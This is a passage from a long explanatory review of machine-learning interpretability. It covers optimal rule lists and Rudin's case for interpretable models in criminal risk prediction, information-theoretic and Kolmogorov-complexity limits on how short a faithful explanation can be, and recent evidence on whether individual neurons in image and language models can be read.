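| 1 | 36.0% | 0.370 | 0.361 | 36.2% |
| 2 | 34.5% | 0.365 | 0.347 | 35.0% |
| 3 | 33.2% | **0.362** | 0.335 | 34.0% |
| 4 | 32.8% | 0.368 | 0.332 | 34.1% |
| 10 | 31.5% | 0.415 | **0.325** | 35.5% |

As rules are added, the training error falls steeply at first and then flattens. With a penalty of 0.01 per rule, the best list has three rules, and with a penalty of 0.001 it has ten. In this example, though, the ten-rule list predicts new cases less accurately than the three-rule list, because its later rules fit chance patterns in the training data.

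Finding the best list is hard because 100 possible conditions give about nine billion ordered lists of five. CORELS avoids checking them all by using the fact that the first matching rule decides each case, so later rules can't undo earlier mistakes. Suppose the best list so far has R = 0.362, and the first two rules of another list already misclassify 35% of all cases. With the penalty for two rules added, R for that list can't be lower than 0.37, however it continues, so CORELS discards every list that begins with those two rules. Once CORELS has checked or discarded every list, the best one found is provably optimal for the training data and the conditions supplied. Angelino and colleagues usually found the optimal list within seconds and proved it optimal within about ten minutes.

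Breiman did not have this option. His 1984 program for building decision trees, CART, chooses one test at a time without looking ahead. He gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin replies that the grades apply to CART rather than to decision trees in general, since CART may have missed better trees. Some of the accuracy that simple models seemed to give up was lost because of weak search, and faster computers have reduced that loss.

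### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In her 2018 paper, Rudin argued that in high-stakes decisions people should use interpretable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched the opaque model perfectly would make that model unnecessary. If the explanation agrees with the model in only 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user doesn't know which cases those are.

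Rudin thinks a well-known analysis by the news organisation ProPublica may have misidentified how COMPAS works. In 2016 ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS scores seem to depend nonlinearly on these. A linear model can't fully capture that relationship, so race may improve its predictions even if COMPAS doesn't use race.

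Rudin also points out that COMPAS does not take the seriousness of the current charge into account, and a judge who doesn't know this can't correct for it. She adds that long questionnaires invite errors. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, nearly three-quarters of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one mistake. This is a good reason to prefer a model with three inputs, even if a longer one is slightly better on clean data.

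Rudin suggested banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, or at least making organisations that introduce an opaque model report how well interpretable ones perform. The weaker proposal seems hard to object to, since it only requires a comparison. She admits that interpretable models can take more computation and expertise to build, and that companies may find it hard to charge for a rule anyone can copy. A readable model also doesn't guarantee good decisions, as the apartment experiments showed. Her case is much weaker where no simple model performs as well as an opaque one, so it matters how often one does.

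### Why noise makes a good simple model likely

Breiman also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set as

R(F, θ) = { f ∈ F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

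Here F is a family of models, such as all decision trees of depth 5, L(f) is the error of model f on the training data, f̂ is the model with the lowest error, and θ is a tolerance. If the best model is wrong on 33% of cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model in F that is wrong on at most 34%. The Rashomon ratio is the share of F that is in the set.

Semenova and colleagues argue that noise, meaning randomness in the outcomes, leads to simple models in four steps:

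1. Noise makes errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases, and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes. The model is now wrong on 26%, and the variance of its error on a single case rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Models then do worse on new data than on the training data. The main term in the bound that Semenova and colleagues prove grows with the square root of the variance, so in this example it would rise by about 46%.
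3. Analysts see this when they test on held-out cases, and they switch to a simpler family of models. When the researchers added noise to four real data sets, the best depth for a decision tree fell.
4. In a simpler family, a larger share of the models is good, because bad models multiply faster than good ones as a family grows. The researchers observed this on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

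If many models predict well, some of them are probably simple. Rudin illustrates this with polynomial curves. If every curve within a large enough distance of a complicated one predicts well, some of those curves will be smoother and easier to describe. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) therefore treats a large Rashomon set as a guarantee that a simple, accurate model exists, provided that certain assumptions hold. The main assumption is that simple models can approximate complex ones reasonably well.

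The argument is plausible and explains the flat results on reoffending, but it doesn't prove that every noisy problem has a readable solution. Its steps are supported separately, and one depends on what analysts choose to do. The tolerance also matters, because courts have used COMPAS on more than a million people, and a loss of one percentage point in accuracy would mean 10,000 more wrong predictions per million people.

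Models with the same accuracy can also disagree about individuals. Dressel and Farid's participants were about as accurate as COMPAS but agreed with it on only 69.2% of defendants. Someone who understands a simple model from the Rashomon set can therefore use it in place of an opaque model from the same set, but doesn't necessarily understand the opaque one.

### Where the gap is larger

Newer models have widened the gap somewhat, even for tables. Developers now train neural networks on many tables in advance, so that a network can predict a new case from a new table's past cases without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports average accuracies of about 85–88% for these pretrained models and 83–86% for boosted trees, with a typical gain of two to four points. Boosted trees are already too complex to follow, so the gap between pretrained models and readable ones may be larger.

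Recent comparisons don't settle how much accuracy simple models give up. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, but only with each other. When the task was to predict a number, sums of curves usually did best, along with short formulas found by computer search. When it was to predict a yes or no, no method was consistently best, so an analyst has to try several before concluding that simple models fail. The methods that did the most to keep models small also took significantly longer to train.

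In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) tried to make pretrained models easier to inspect by replacing the last layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. On 55 data sets, this version performed about as well as existing pretrained models. A user can see that a prediction rests mostly on, say, five earlier borrowers. The result shows that one step of a model can be made readable without hurting performance, but the rest of the network, which determines how similar two borrowers are, is as opaque as before.

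No model small enough to read has come close to the performance of large networks on images or language. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate both fields and attributes this to the lack of noise. A picture of a chair always shows a chair, so a model can keep improving until it is nearly perfect. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which a complicated function determines every outcome exactly. The argument that noise allows simple models to perform as well as complex ones does not apply in that case.

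Noise can't be the whole explanation. Predicting the next word is a noisy task, since a sentence that begins "She ordered a" can continue in hundreds of ways. Yet Kaplan and colleagues found that log loss kept falling as language models grew. Grammar, facts and topic all affect which words are likely, and a larger model can capture more of this structure. The available records on reoffending seem to contain little structure of this kind. Risk falls with age and rises with prior offences, and a few rules capture most of that.

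How much accuracy a simple model gives up also depends on the quality of its inputs. "Number of prior offences" is already a good summary of years of police and court records, because people defined and counted it. The brightness of one pixel, by contrast, indicates almost nothing about whether a photograph shows a chair. If someone first listed the legs, seat and back in each photograph, a short rule might identify the chairs, but making that list takes a large network. For this reason, Rudin limits her claim about tables to data with meaningful features. In her own work on New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set, while reading the models and correcting the data brought significant improvements.

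Better inputs could also make reoffending look less noisy. Bansak asks whether it is fundamentally hard to predict or whether nobody has collected the right data. Lin and colleagues found some evidence that useful data was missing. In two other sets of records, their logistic regression ranked people by risk more accurately after they added ten facts about matters such as employment and drug use. In one set, 80% of those who went back to prison were in the half it ranked as riskiest. Lin and colleagues did not test whether a complex model could have used the extra facts better.

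## The 2026 theorem on explanation length and accuracy

The court records show how much accuracy simple models lost on one kind of data. Researchers have also looked for trade-offs that hold for any data, and a 2026 theorem states conditions under which an accurate model can't have a short and exact explanation. An older theory gives the general form of the trade-off.

### The information bottleneck

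Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) asked in *The information bottleneck method* how far one can shorten an input X while keeping what it reveals about an outcome Y. For example, X might be a photograph of a face and Y the person's name. Someone replaces X with a summary T and then predicts Y from T alone.

The method measures both the size and the usefulness of the summary in bits. I(X;T) is the average number of bits that T reveals about X, and I(T;Y) is the average number it reveals about Y. The best summary is the one with the lowest value of

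I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β is a positive number that sets how much prediction matters. When β is close to zero, the best summary discards almost everything, and when β is very large, only prediction counts, as *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* explains. CORELS makes a similar trade when it charges a price for each rule.

The second term is closely related to log loss. If someone makes the best possible predictions from T, every extra bit that T reveals about Y lowers their expected log loss by one bit. (Log loss in bits uses logarithms to base 2, so it rises by one each time the probability halves.)

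Raising β from zero traces a curve, which gives the most that a summary of each size can reveal about Y. *On the Difference Between the Information Bottleneck and the Deep Information Bottleneck* (2019) notes that the problem has an exact solution when X and Y follow a joint bell curve. If X explains 75% of the variance in Y, the solution gives these values:

| Bits kept about X | Bits known about Y | Gain from the last bit |
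|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| No limit | 1.00 | |

The returns fall because the best summary keeps the most useful distinctions first. T can't reveal more about Y than X does, because it gets all its information about Y from X, as *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) points out. The curve can also never bend upwards. Someone could use a one-bit summary for half of all cases and a three-bit summary for the other half, which averages two bits. The best two-bit summary must do at least as well as this mixture, so the third bit can't add more than the second did.

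However, the bottleneck measures only how much of the input a summary keeps, not how hard the summary is to compute. Whether a photograph shows a chair is a single bit, but computing that bit from the pixels takes a large network. A theory about explanations of models needs a measure of how long the explanation itself has to be.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints it and then stops. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. So do the first million digits of π, although they look random. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest program has to contain roughly the whole list.

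Most strings, like the coin flips, have no program much shorter than themselves. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but too few short programs to produce them all, so fewer than one string in 1,000 has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give this counting argument and also show that the choice of programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. This is because adding a translator turns a Java program into a program in another language, and the translator's length doesn't depend on the string.

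No program can compute the complexity of every string. Suppose that a program of one million bits could. A slightly longer program could then use it to search for the first string with a complexity of at least two million bits, and print that string. This is a contradiction, because no program shorter than two million bits can print a string of that complexity.

### Four conditions that can't all hold

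Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider a model that takes a question and gives a probability to every possible answer. They prove that the following four conditions are incompatible:

- **The environment is complex.** The measure is C(Y|X), the length of the shortest program that prints the right answer Y when given the question X, averaged over questions and answers.
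- **The model performs well.** Its expected log loss is low. This is the loss for the whole answer, which is the sum of the losses for its tokens.
- **The explanation is interpretable.** Interpretability is hard to define, so Suzuki and Wang only require that the explanation is short. A short explanation may still be hard to understand, but nobody can take in one that is too long to read.
- **The explanation is completely faithful.** A fixed program, called the interpretation function, can use the explanation to compute the model's probability for any answer, to any desired precision.

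The theorem states that

E[−log₂ Q(Y|X)] + E[ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1)] ≥ E[C(Y|X)] + c

where E is the average over questions and their right answers, Q(Y|X) is the probability the model gives to the right answer, and ℓ is the length of the explanation in bits. The constant c is negative and doesn't depend on the model, the question or the answer. If we ignore c and the logarithm, the log loss and the length of the explanation must add up to at least the complexity of the right answers. When that complexity is 10,000 bits and the log loss is 1,000, the explanation needs about 9,000.

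Each explanation needs to cover only the model's answers to one question. An explanation of the model's answers to all questions must be at least as long, up to a constant. The theorem also applies to mechanistic explanations, because one can treat a network's activations as part of its output.

People may be able to understand a long explanation if it is repetitive. Suzuki and Wang argue that someone could then write a much shorter explanation that exploits the repetition, and the theorem would apply to that one too.

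### The proof as a message in three parts

Suppose that two people know the question and one of them wants to send the other the right answer. The sender's message has three parts:

1. a decoding program, which is the same for every model and question
2. the complete explanation, which lets the receiver compute the model's probability for every possible answer
3. a code word that picks out the right answer

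The code word is short if the model gave the right answer a high probability. Both people list the possible answers in the same order and give each one a section of the line from 0 to 1 that is as wide as its probability. The code word is a binary fraction inside the right answer's section, and a wide section takes fewer digits to specify than a narrow one. An answer with probability 1/8 needs three bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 needs ten, plus at most four more in either case. The code word's length is therefore about equal to the model's log loss on that answer.

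The receiver works out the probabilities from the explanation, draws the same line and reads off the answer. The receiver also needs to know where the explanation ends, which accounts for the term 2 log₂(ℓ + 1).

The three parts together form a program that prints the right answer when given the question. By definition, no such program can be shorter than C(Y|X), so the log loss and the lengths of the explanation and the fixed parts must add up to at least C(Y|X). Moving the length of the fixed parts to the other side gives the constant c, and averaging over questions and answers gives the theorem.

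### A 1,200-character answer

A model's weights are a complete explanation of it, but one far too long to follow. By Suzuki and Wang's figures, even a small model with 7 billion parameters is 56 billion bits long, which would take about 14 years to read day and night.

The theorem does not show that a complete explanation has to be this long. A program can always print an answer by containing it word for word, so an answer's complexity can't exceed its length by more than a constant. The theorem therefore never requires the explanation for one question to be much longer than the answer. For a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, it sets essentially no minimum length.

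Suppose the right answer is a random string of 1,200 characters. At 7 bits per character, it is 8,400 bits long, and its complexity will be close to that. A model that always gives this answer has a log loss of zero, so its explanation must be almost as long as the answer.

Ordinary English is far more predictable. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) reports an average log loss of 2.56 nats per token for a language model, which is 3.7 bits per token, or about one bit per character. *Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (2026) uses no language model and estimates 0.77 bits per character for English prose without punctuation. At one bit per character, the complexity of the answer falls to about 1,200 bits.

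| Right answer | Complexity | Model's log loss | Shortest explanation the theorem allows, ignoring c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 8,400 bits | 0 bits | 8,374 bits (1,196 characters) |
| Random characters | 8,400 bits | 8,400 bits | no limit |
| Ordinary English | 1,200 bits | 0 bits | 1,180 bits (169 characters) |
| Ordinary English | 1,200 bits | 900 bits | 284 bits (41 characters) |
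| Ordinary English | 1,200 bits | 1,200 bits | no limit |

The theorem only rules out explanations shorter than a sentence or two, even for a model that predicts the English answer perfectly. If the model has a typical log loss of one bit per character, the theorem doesn't rule out any explanation, however short.

The table may understate how long an explanation must be. One bit per character assumes some statistical knowledge of English, and a program that starts without it would have to include it. The true complexity of a single English answer is therefore probably somewhere between 1,200 and 8,400 bits. The required length still couldn't exceed the length of the answer by more than a constant.

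### The theorem is strongest for memorised facts

The English answer differs from the random one in more than complexity, because many English answers to a question may be acceptable and even a perfect model can't predict which one a person will write. This variety makes the answer more complex, but it also raises the model's log loss by about the same amount, so the two increases cancel out.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2004), in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, prove a general version of this. The entropy of an outcome is the lowest log loss any model can achieve. The outcome's average complexity exceeds its entropy by at most the complexity of the true probabilities plus a constant. If a short program can compute the probability of each outcome, the theorem has almost no consequences for explanations.

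In Proposition 7, Suzuki and Wang show by example that log loss doesn't always account for the whole bound. The example has one question, whose only right answer is a long string with no pattern. Because the answer is certain, the best possible log loss is zero, but the complexity can be arbitrarily high. A model can get the answer right only if it has stored the string, and a complete explanation has to contain the string too.

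This example is artificial, but real models also store facts that don't follow from any rule. The bound becomes much larger if we treat a long list of questions about such facts as a single question. For example, suppose a model stores a directory of a million people with random seven-digit phone numbers. Each number has a complexity of about 23 bits, so a complete explanation of the model needs about 23 million bits. That is seven million digits, a hundred times the record for memorising digits of π, which Suzuki and Wang give as 70,000.

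A complete explanation of a large language model would surely be too long for anyone to remember, but much of that length would be the many names, dates and quotations the model stores. A useful explanation can leave these out. For example, "The model looks the number up in a stored list" explains the directory model without listing any phone numbers.

Suzuki and Wang also show that a simple model can be accurate even in a complex environment. They start with a simple set of probabilities and move a tiny amount of probability from one answer to another that takes an enormously long program to describe. The true probabilities are now very complex, but the original simple model is still almost exactly as accurate as the best possible one. They therefore had to measure the complexity of individual answers. If they had used the complexity of the true probabilities, they could only have ruled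 out short explanations for perfect models.

### The unknown constant

The worked example omits c, which can easily be larger than everything else in the inequality. It includes the decoding program, the interpretation function and some translators between programming languages. If c were −1,200 bits, it would cancel the whole requirement for the English answer, and these fixed programs are almost certainly longer than 1,200 bits, which is only about 170 characters of code. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that Kolmogorov complexity is meaningful only for strings of increasing length, and that a statement about the exact complexity of one string means little.

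The constant is a particular problem for explanations in plain English. The interpretation function would have to turn an English description of a model into exact probabilities, which might require a language model with billions of parameters. The function's length counts towards c three times in the published proof, although more careful algebra would reduce this to about once. Either way, the theorem would place no limit on the length of an English explanation unless the right answers were billions of bits long.

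An interpretation function could contain a copy of the model being explained, in which case the model's name would be a short and completely faithful explanation. This can't work for every model, because the theorem uses the same interpretation function for all of them, but it shows how much the length of a faithful explanation depends on what the reader already knows. Prior knowledge similarly lets people remember "911" as one chunk instead of three digits. The theorem bounds how much an explanation must add to the reader's knowledge, but it doesn't address how much a human reader can already know.

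### Nobody can calculate the bound

To apply the theorem to a real model, one would have to prove that the right answers are complex, meaning that they have no short description. Compression programs such as gzip can't prove this, because they can only show that a short description exists. The counting argument shows that most strings have no short description, but not which ones. For a particular string, nobody can prove that the complexity is above a certain threshold, which depends on the axioms used in the proof.

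Suzuki and Wang accept that the average complexity of answers in a real environment is practically impossible to compute. They rely instead on the hypothesis that no short program can produce good text. Their evidence is that programs could not write well until large language models arrived. This is reasonable evidence that a good text generator has to be long, but much weaker evidence about the quantity in the theorem, because even the best short answer has low complexity simply by being short.

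The paper concludes that developers and regulators should stop expecting complete faithfulness and aim to explain the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use. This advice is sensible, but the theorem supports it less than the paper's title suggests, because it doesn't rule out a short and complete explanation for most single answers. The number of separate facts a large language model has stored is a better reason to doubt that the model has a short and complete explanation.

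### Approximate and partial explanations

The theorem covers only explanations that are completely faithful, and Suzuki and Wang leave incomplete ones to future work. But it also limits explanations that are slightly wrong, because an explanation that gives approximate probabilities is a complete explanation of a second model with exactly those probabilities. The inequality holds for that model too. If its log loss is ten bits higher than the original's, the shortest explanation the theorem allows is only about ten bits shorter. So where the theorem requires a long explanation, a small loss of faithfulness doesn't shorten it much unless it comes with a substantial loss of accuracy.

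Sometimes people accept that loss and use the simpler model. A CORELS rule list, for example, is a complete explanation of its own predictions.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, earlier asked how closely a short explanation can match a model, leaving aside whether the model itself is accurate. He defines ε(k) as the smallest error of any explanation with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most k bits. This error never rises as k grows, and it reaches zero when k equals the complexity of the model. Any simpler explanation must differ from the model on some inputs.

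That last result follows almost directly from the definition, since the complexity of a model is the length of its shortest exact description. It also doesn't establish how many inputs the explanation gets wrong, or whether those inputs matter to anyone. Rao's results about the shape of the trade-off are more informative. For models whose output changes smoothly, the complexity of an explanation can grow exponentially with the number of input variables. For example, a table that divides each variable into ten ranges has 100 cells with two variables and ten billion with ten. Rao also shows that an explanation can be much simpler if it only has to be accurate in one region, such as loan applications similar to a particular applicant's.

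The table assumes that the model varies in every direction and has no further structure. An explanation of a real model may be far shorter if most inputs hardly matter or the model combines them in a regular way. Nobody can calculate ε(k) for a large network, so researchers have to try explanations and measure their accuracy.

Some useful explanations don't give probabilities. For example, "the predicted risk falls with age" can be true of a model, but it isn't enough to calculate any prediction. Neither theorem sets a minimum length for statements like this.

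### Finding a short explanation

Even when a short explanation exists, it may be hard to find. Suppose researchers want the smallest circuit, meaning a set of connected neurons, that carries out some step in a network of 100 neurons. A network that size has about 10³⁰ sets of neurons, and checking a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Theorists have studied how the effort grows for various models and kinds of explanation, in papers such as *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) and *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025). Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, cited in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), found that many versions of the circuit problem are intractable in the worst case, so no method is likely to be fast on every network. Practical methods avoid the exhaustive search. The computation needed by the method in *Scalable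 Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) grows only with the square of the number of places in the network that it compares. But *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that different methods can find different circuits for the same behaviour.

Although the search is hard in the worst case, it may still be feasible for trained networks, which may have more structure than the hardest examples. The explanation also only needs to be short enough to follow, not the shortest possible.

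Suzuki and Wang's bound holds for every explanation, including any that an AI writes. But AI may well find short explanations that people have missed. Testing a proposed explanation is usually much easier than thinking of one, since researchers can compare its predictions with the model's on thousands of new inputs. A program that tried short formulas could probably recover the rule behind the insect populations in seconds, and a person could then check it with a calculator.

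## InceptionV1: whether single neurons can be read as a network grows

Researchers who want a short explanation of a neural network often start with single neurons. They run many inputs through the network and collect the ones that activate one neuron most strongly. If nearly all of these are pictures of wheels, "wheels" is a good first description of the neuron. Larger networks have more neurons, and researchers have long disagreed about whether each one is harder to describe.

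### Olah's curve

Chris Olah, who worked on interpretability at OpenAI in 2019, thought that networks become harder to interpret, then easier, then harder again as they get stronger. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger drew this as a curve in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (posted as evhub, 2019), and Olah commented that the post was a "pretty accurate description" of his views.

Olah offered the curve only as an intuition. It starts with simple models, which are easy to read. Somewhat stronger models have confused concepts that don't match anything a person would recognise. Around human performance, the concepts become crisp and the models become easier to read again, until they get so strong that they rely on increasingly alien concepts. The examples range from networks that classify handwritten digits to InceptionV1, a much stronger network from 2014 that sorts photographs into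 1,000 categories.

A commenter asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, would be on the curve. Olah could only speculate, but he expected it to have concepts that human players lack, and he hoped that people could understand them with effort. He thought concepts on the last part of the curve would be extremely useful to anyone who mastered them but would take more and more work to master.

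Daniel Filan, who later reviewed the post, found the evidence for the rising part weak. Stronger image classifiers seemed to have concepts closer to human ones, but nobody knew how the networks constructed them. When researchers searched freely for the image that activated a neuron most, the result was often unrecognizable. Filan added that a network could use simple concepts that are still hard to find, just as neuroscientists can't recover a person's concepts from the brain's wiring.

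### The neuron for cats and cars

Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues tried to settle such questions by studying InceptionV1 neuron by neuron, and published some of the results in *Zoom In* (2020). They looked at the images that activated each neuron and the weights between neurons. In one circuit, or group of connected neurons, a neuron that responded to cars got its input from neurons for windows in the upper part of the image and wheels in the lower part.

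Researchers could not make sense of other neurons. The most famous responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. In the last layer of InceptionV1, almost every neuron was hard to interpret.

The leading explanation was *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting unrelated features share neurons. (A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the presence of a cat's face.) An invented network with four neurons shows how this could work. It stores six features by giving each one a different pair of neurons:

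| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | on | on | | |
| Car front | on | | on | |
| Violin | on | | | on |
| Mushroom | | on | on | |
| Lighthouse | | on | | on |
| Teapot | | | on | on |

Neuron 1 responds to cat faces, car fronts and violins, which are unrelated. The network can still tell them apart, because a neuron in the next layer can detect a car front by responding only when neurons 1 and 3 are both on. Using pairs to represent features saves many more neurons as the network grows, since 1,000 neurons form 499,500 pairs.

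The scheme fails when too many features are present at once. A cat face and a teapot together switch on all four neurons, but so do a car front and a lighthouse. Superposition therefore works only if most features are absent most of the time, which is true of photographs and text.

If networks work this way, we can learn very little from single neurons. The pairing of cats and cars in one neuron would be arbitrary, because the network could have paired the features differently and performed just as well. Researchers would have to separate the features before they could interpret the network.

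### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers tried to undo the sharing with a *sparse autoencoder*, which is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large list. It takes the activations x, gives each feature on its list a strength fᵢ, and uses those strengths to produce a reconstruction x̂. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction and the second charges a price for using features, much as CORELS charges for each rule. In the four-neuron example, a successful autoencoder would rewrite the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) as "car front, strength 1".

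Anthropic first used the method on a small one-layer language model in 2023, and then on Claude 3 Sonnet, as *Easily Interpretable Summary of New Interpretability Paper* recounts. The features were often easier to name than neurons, but the reconstructions lost a lot of information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) estimates that when researchers replace the activations at one layer of a language model with the autoencoder's version, the model usually predicts the next token only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Predictions may get even worse when researchers study a circuit, because they have to replace several layers at once.

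A plausible list of features is also weak evidence that the network uses them. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain scan in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. By the end of that year, Smith, Nanda and colleagues had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly.

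### Why Cammarata changed his mind

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that he and the rest of the field misread the evidence for superposition. He labels the essay a working hypothesis. It drew attention well beyond the field, and Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was among those who praised it.

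Cammarata's best argument concerns a circuit that he and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons in the next layer. They took this to be superposition, with the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. But superposition is only useful if later neurons do recover the feature, as when a neuron in the invented network detects a car front from neurons 1 and 3. Cammarata now reports that nothing in InceptionV1 reads that combination of dog neurons. He never saw another circuit like it, and as far as he knows nobody has published one.

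He also now explains the neuron that responded to cats and cars as a detector of a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's report on the essay.

As for the last layer, Cammarata blames InceptionV1's architecture, the way its designers arranged and connected the layers. He says the old design made the later layers overflow, and weak tools for examining neurons made them look even more incoherent. Developers have since changed their designs to help deep layers learn better. When Cammarata made such changes to InceptionV1, without changing its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easily interpretable.

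This experiment is strong evidence that superposition isn't what made InceptionV1's neurons hard to read. If the cause had been too few neurons, the same number trained on the same photographs should have been just as hard to read. The original network is still hard to read, though, and when Cammarata retrained the same design, its deep layers came out messy again. He thinks the least legible neurons in those layers had merely come to respond to related things as well.

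### The same network at different sizes

Cammarata then trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. The smaller versions had coarser concepts, so one neuron might cover many kinds of car, whereas a larger version had separate neurons for specific cars.

The small versions of InceptionV1 test superposition better than the large ones. Linsefors (2026) notes in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that a network with spare capacity doesn't need to compress its features. A small network has little spare capacity, so it should be the most likely to make unrelated features share neurons. According to Cammarata, it merges related features instead.

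The result also casts doubt on the first dip in Olah's curve. A neuron for all cars is crude but easy to understand. Some of the confusion that researchers found in early networks may have come from poor design rather than weakness. The experiment can't test the last part of the curve, because sorting photographs into categories that people invented is unlikely to require alien concepts.

### Ninety per cent of neuron poles

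Language models have to represent many more than 1,000 categories, and earlier attempts to read their neurons had gone badly. In Anthropic's one-layer model of 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used AI to label neurons and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

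Cammarata's preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B, Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter language model, are far higher. Neurons in such models can output positive or negative numbers, and the two signs may have different jobs, so he counts them separately and calls them poles. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He found similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters.

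The models, tools and criteria all changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the rise doesn't measure progress on a single scale. The 90% also depends on what counts as one job. The "Trump" neuron responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Donald Trump, and the "Titanic" neuron to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting these weak responses as separate jobs would lower the figure. Cammarata accepts this and advises against relying on any single score.

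He thinks most of the remaining polysemantic neurons come from *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron develops new functions from its existing ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy". It then came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step made sense, but anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think its functions were unrelated.

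This is a plausible account of that neuron, and Cammarata supports it by watching neurons change during training. Without such a record, the idea is too easy to apply, because an imaginative person can connect almost any two concepts in a few steps, including cats and cars. Méloux and colleagues' warning about random networks applies here too. An explanation of a real neuron is more convincing if the same person can't find an equally good one for a random mixture of neurons.

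### Tests on modern language models

In November 2026 Cammarata and four colleagues at the start-up Goodfire published more systematic evidence. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) examines a newer Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The model is a mixture of experts, so it sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts.

For each token, they switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations, and the model's log loss rose by only 2.9%. A person may therefore be able to ignore most neurons most of the time. But the rise is very roughly equivalent to making the model a third smaller, based on Kaplan and colleagues' rule that doubling a model's parameters cuts its loss by about 5%.

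They also tested AI agents' short descriptions of neurons. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, though this was an easy test. Most of the neurons had one function, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Shone and Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at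 once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

### Larger models use more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues' figure of 92.2% comes from one model, so it can't show what happens as models grow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters and measured how many neurons each model must keep on each token for its log loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

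Seventeen of the models were dense, meaning they use all their neurons for every token. In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

| Dense family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
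|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

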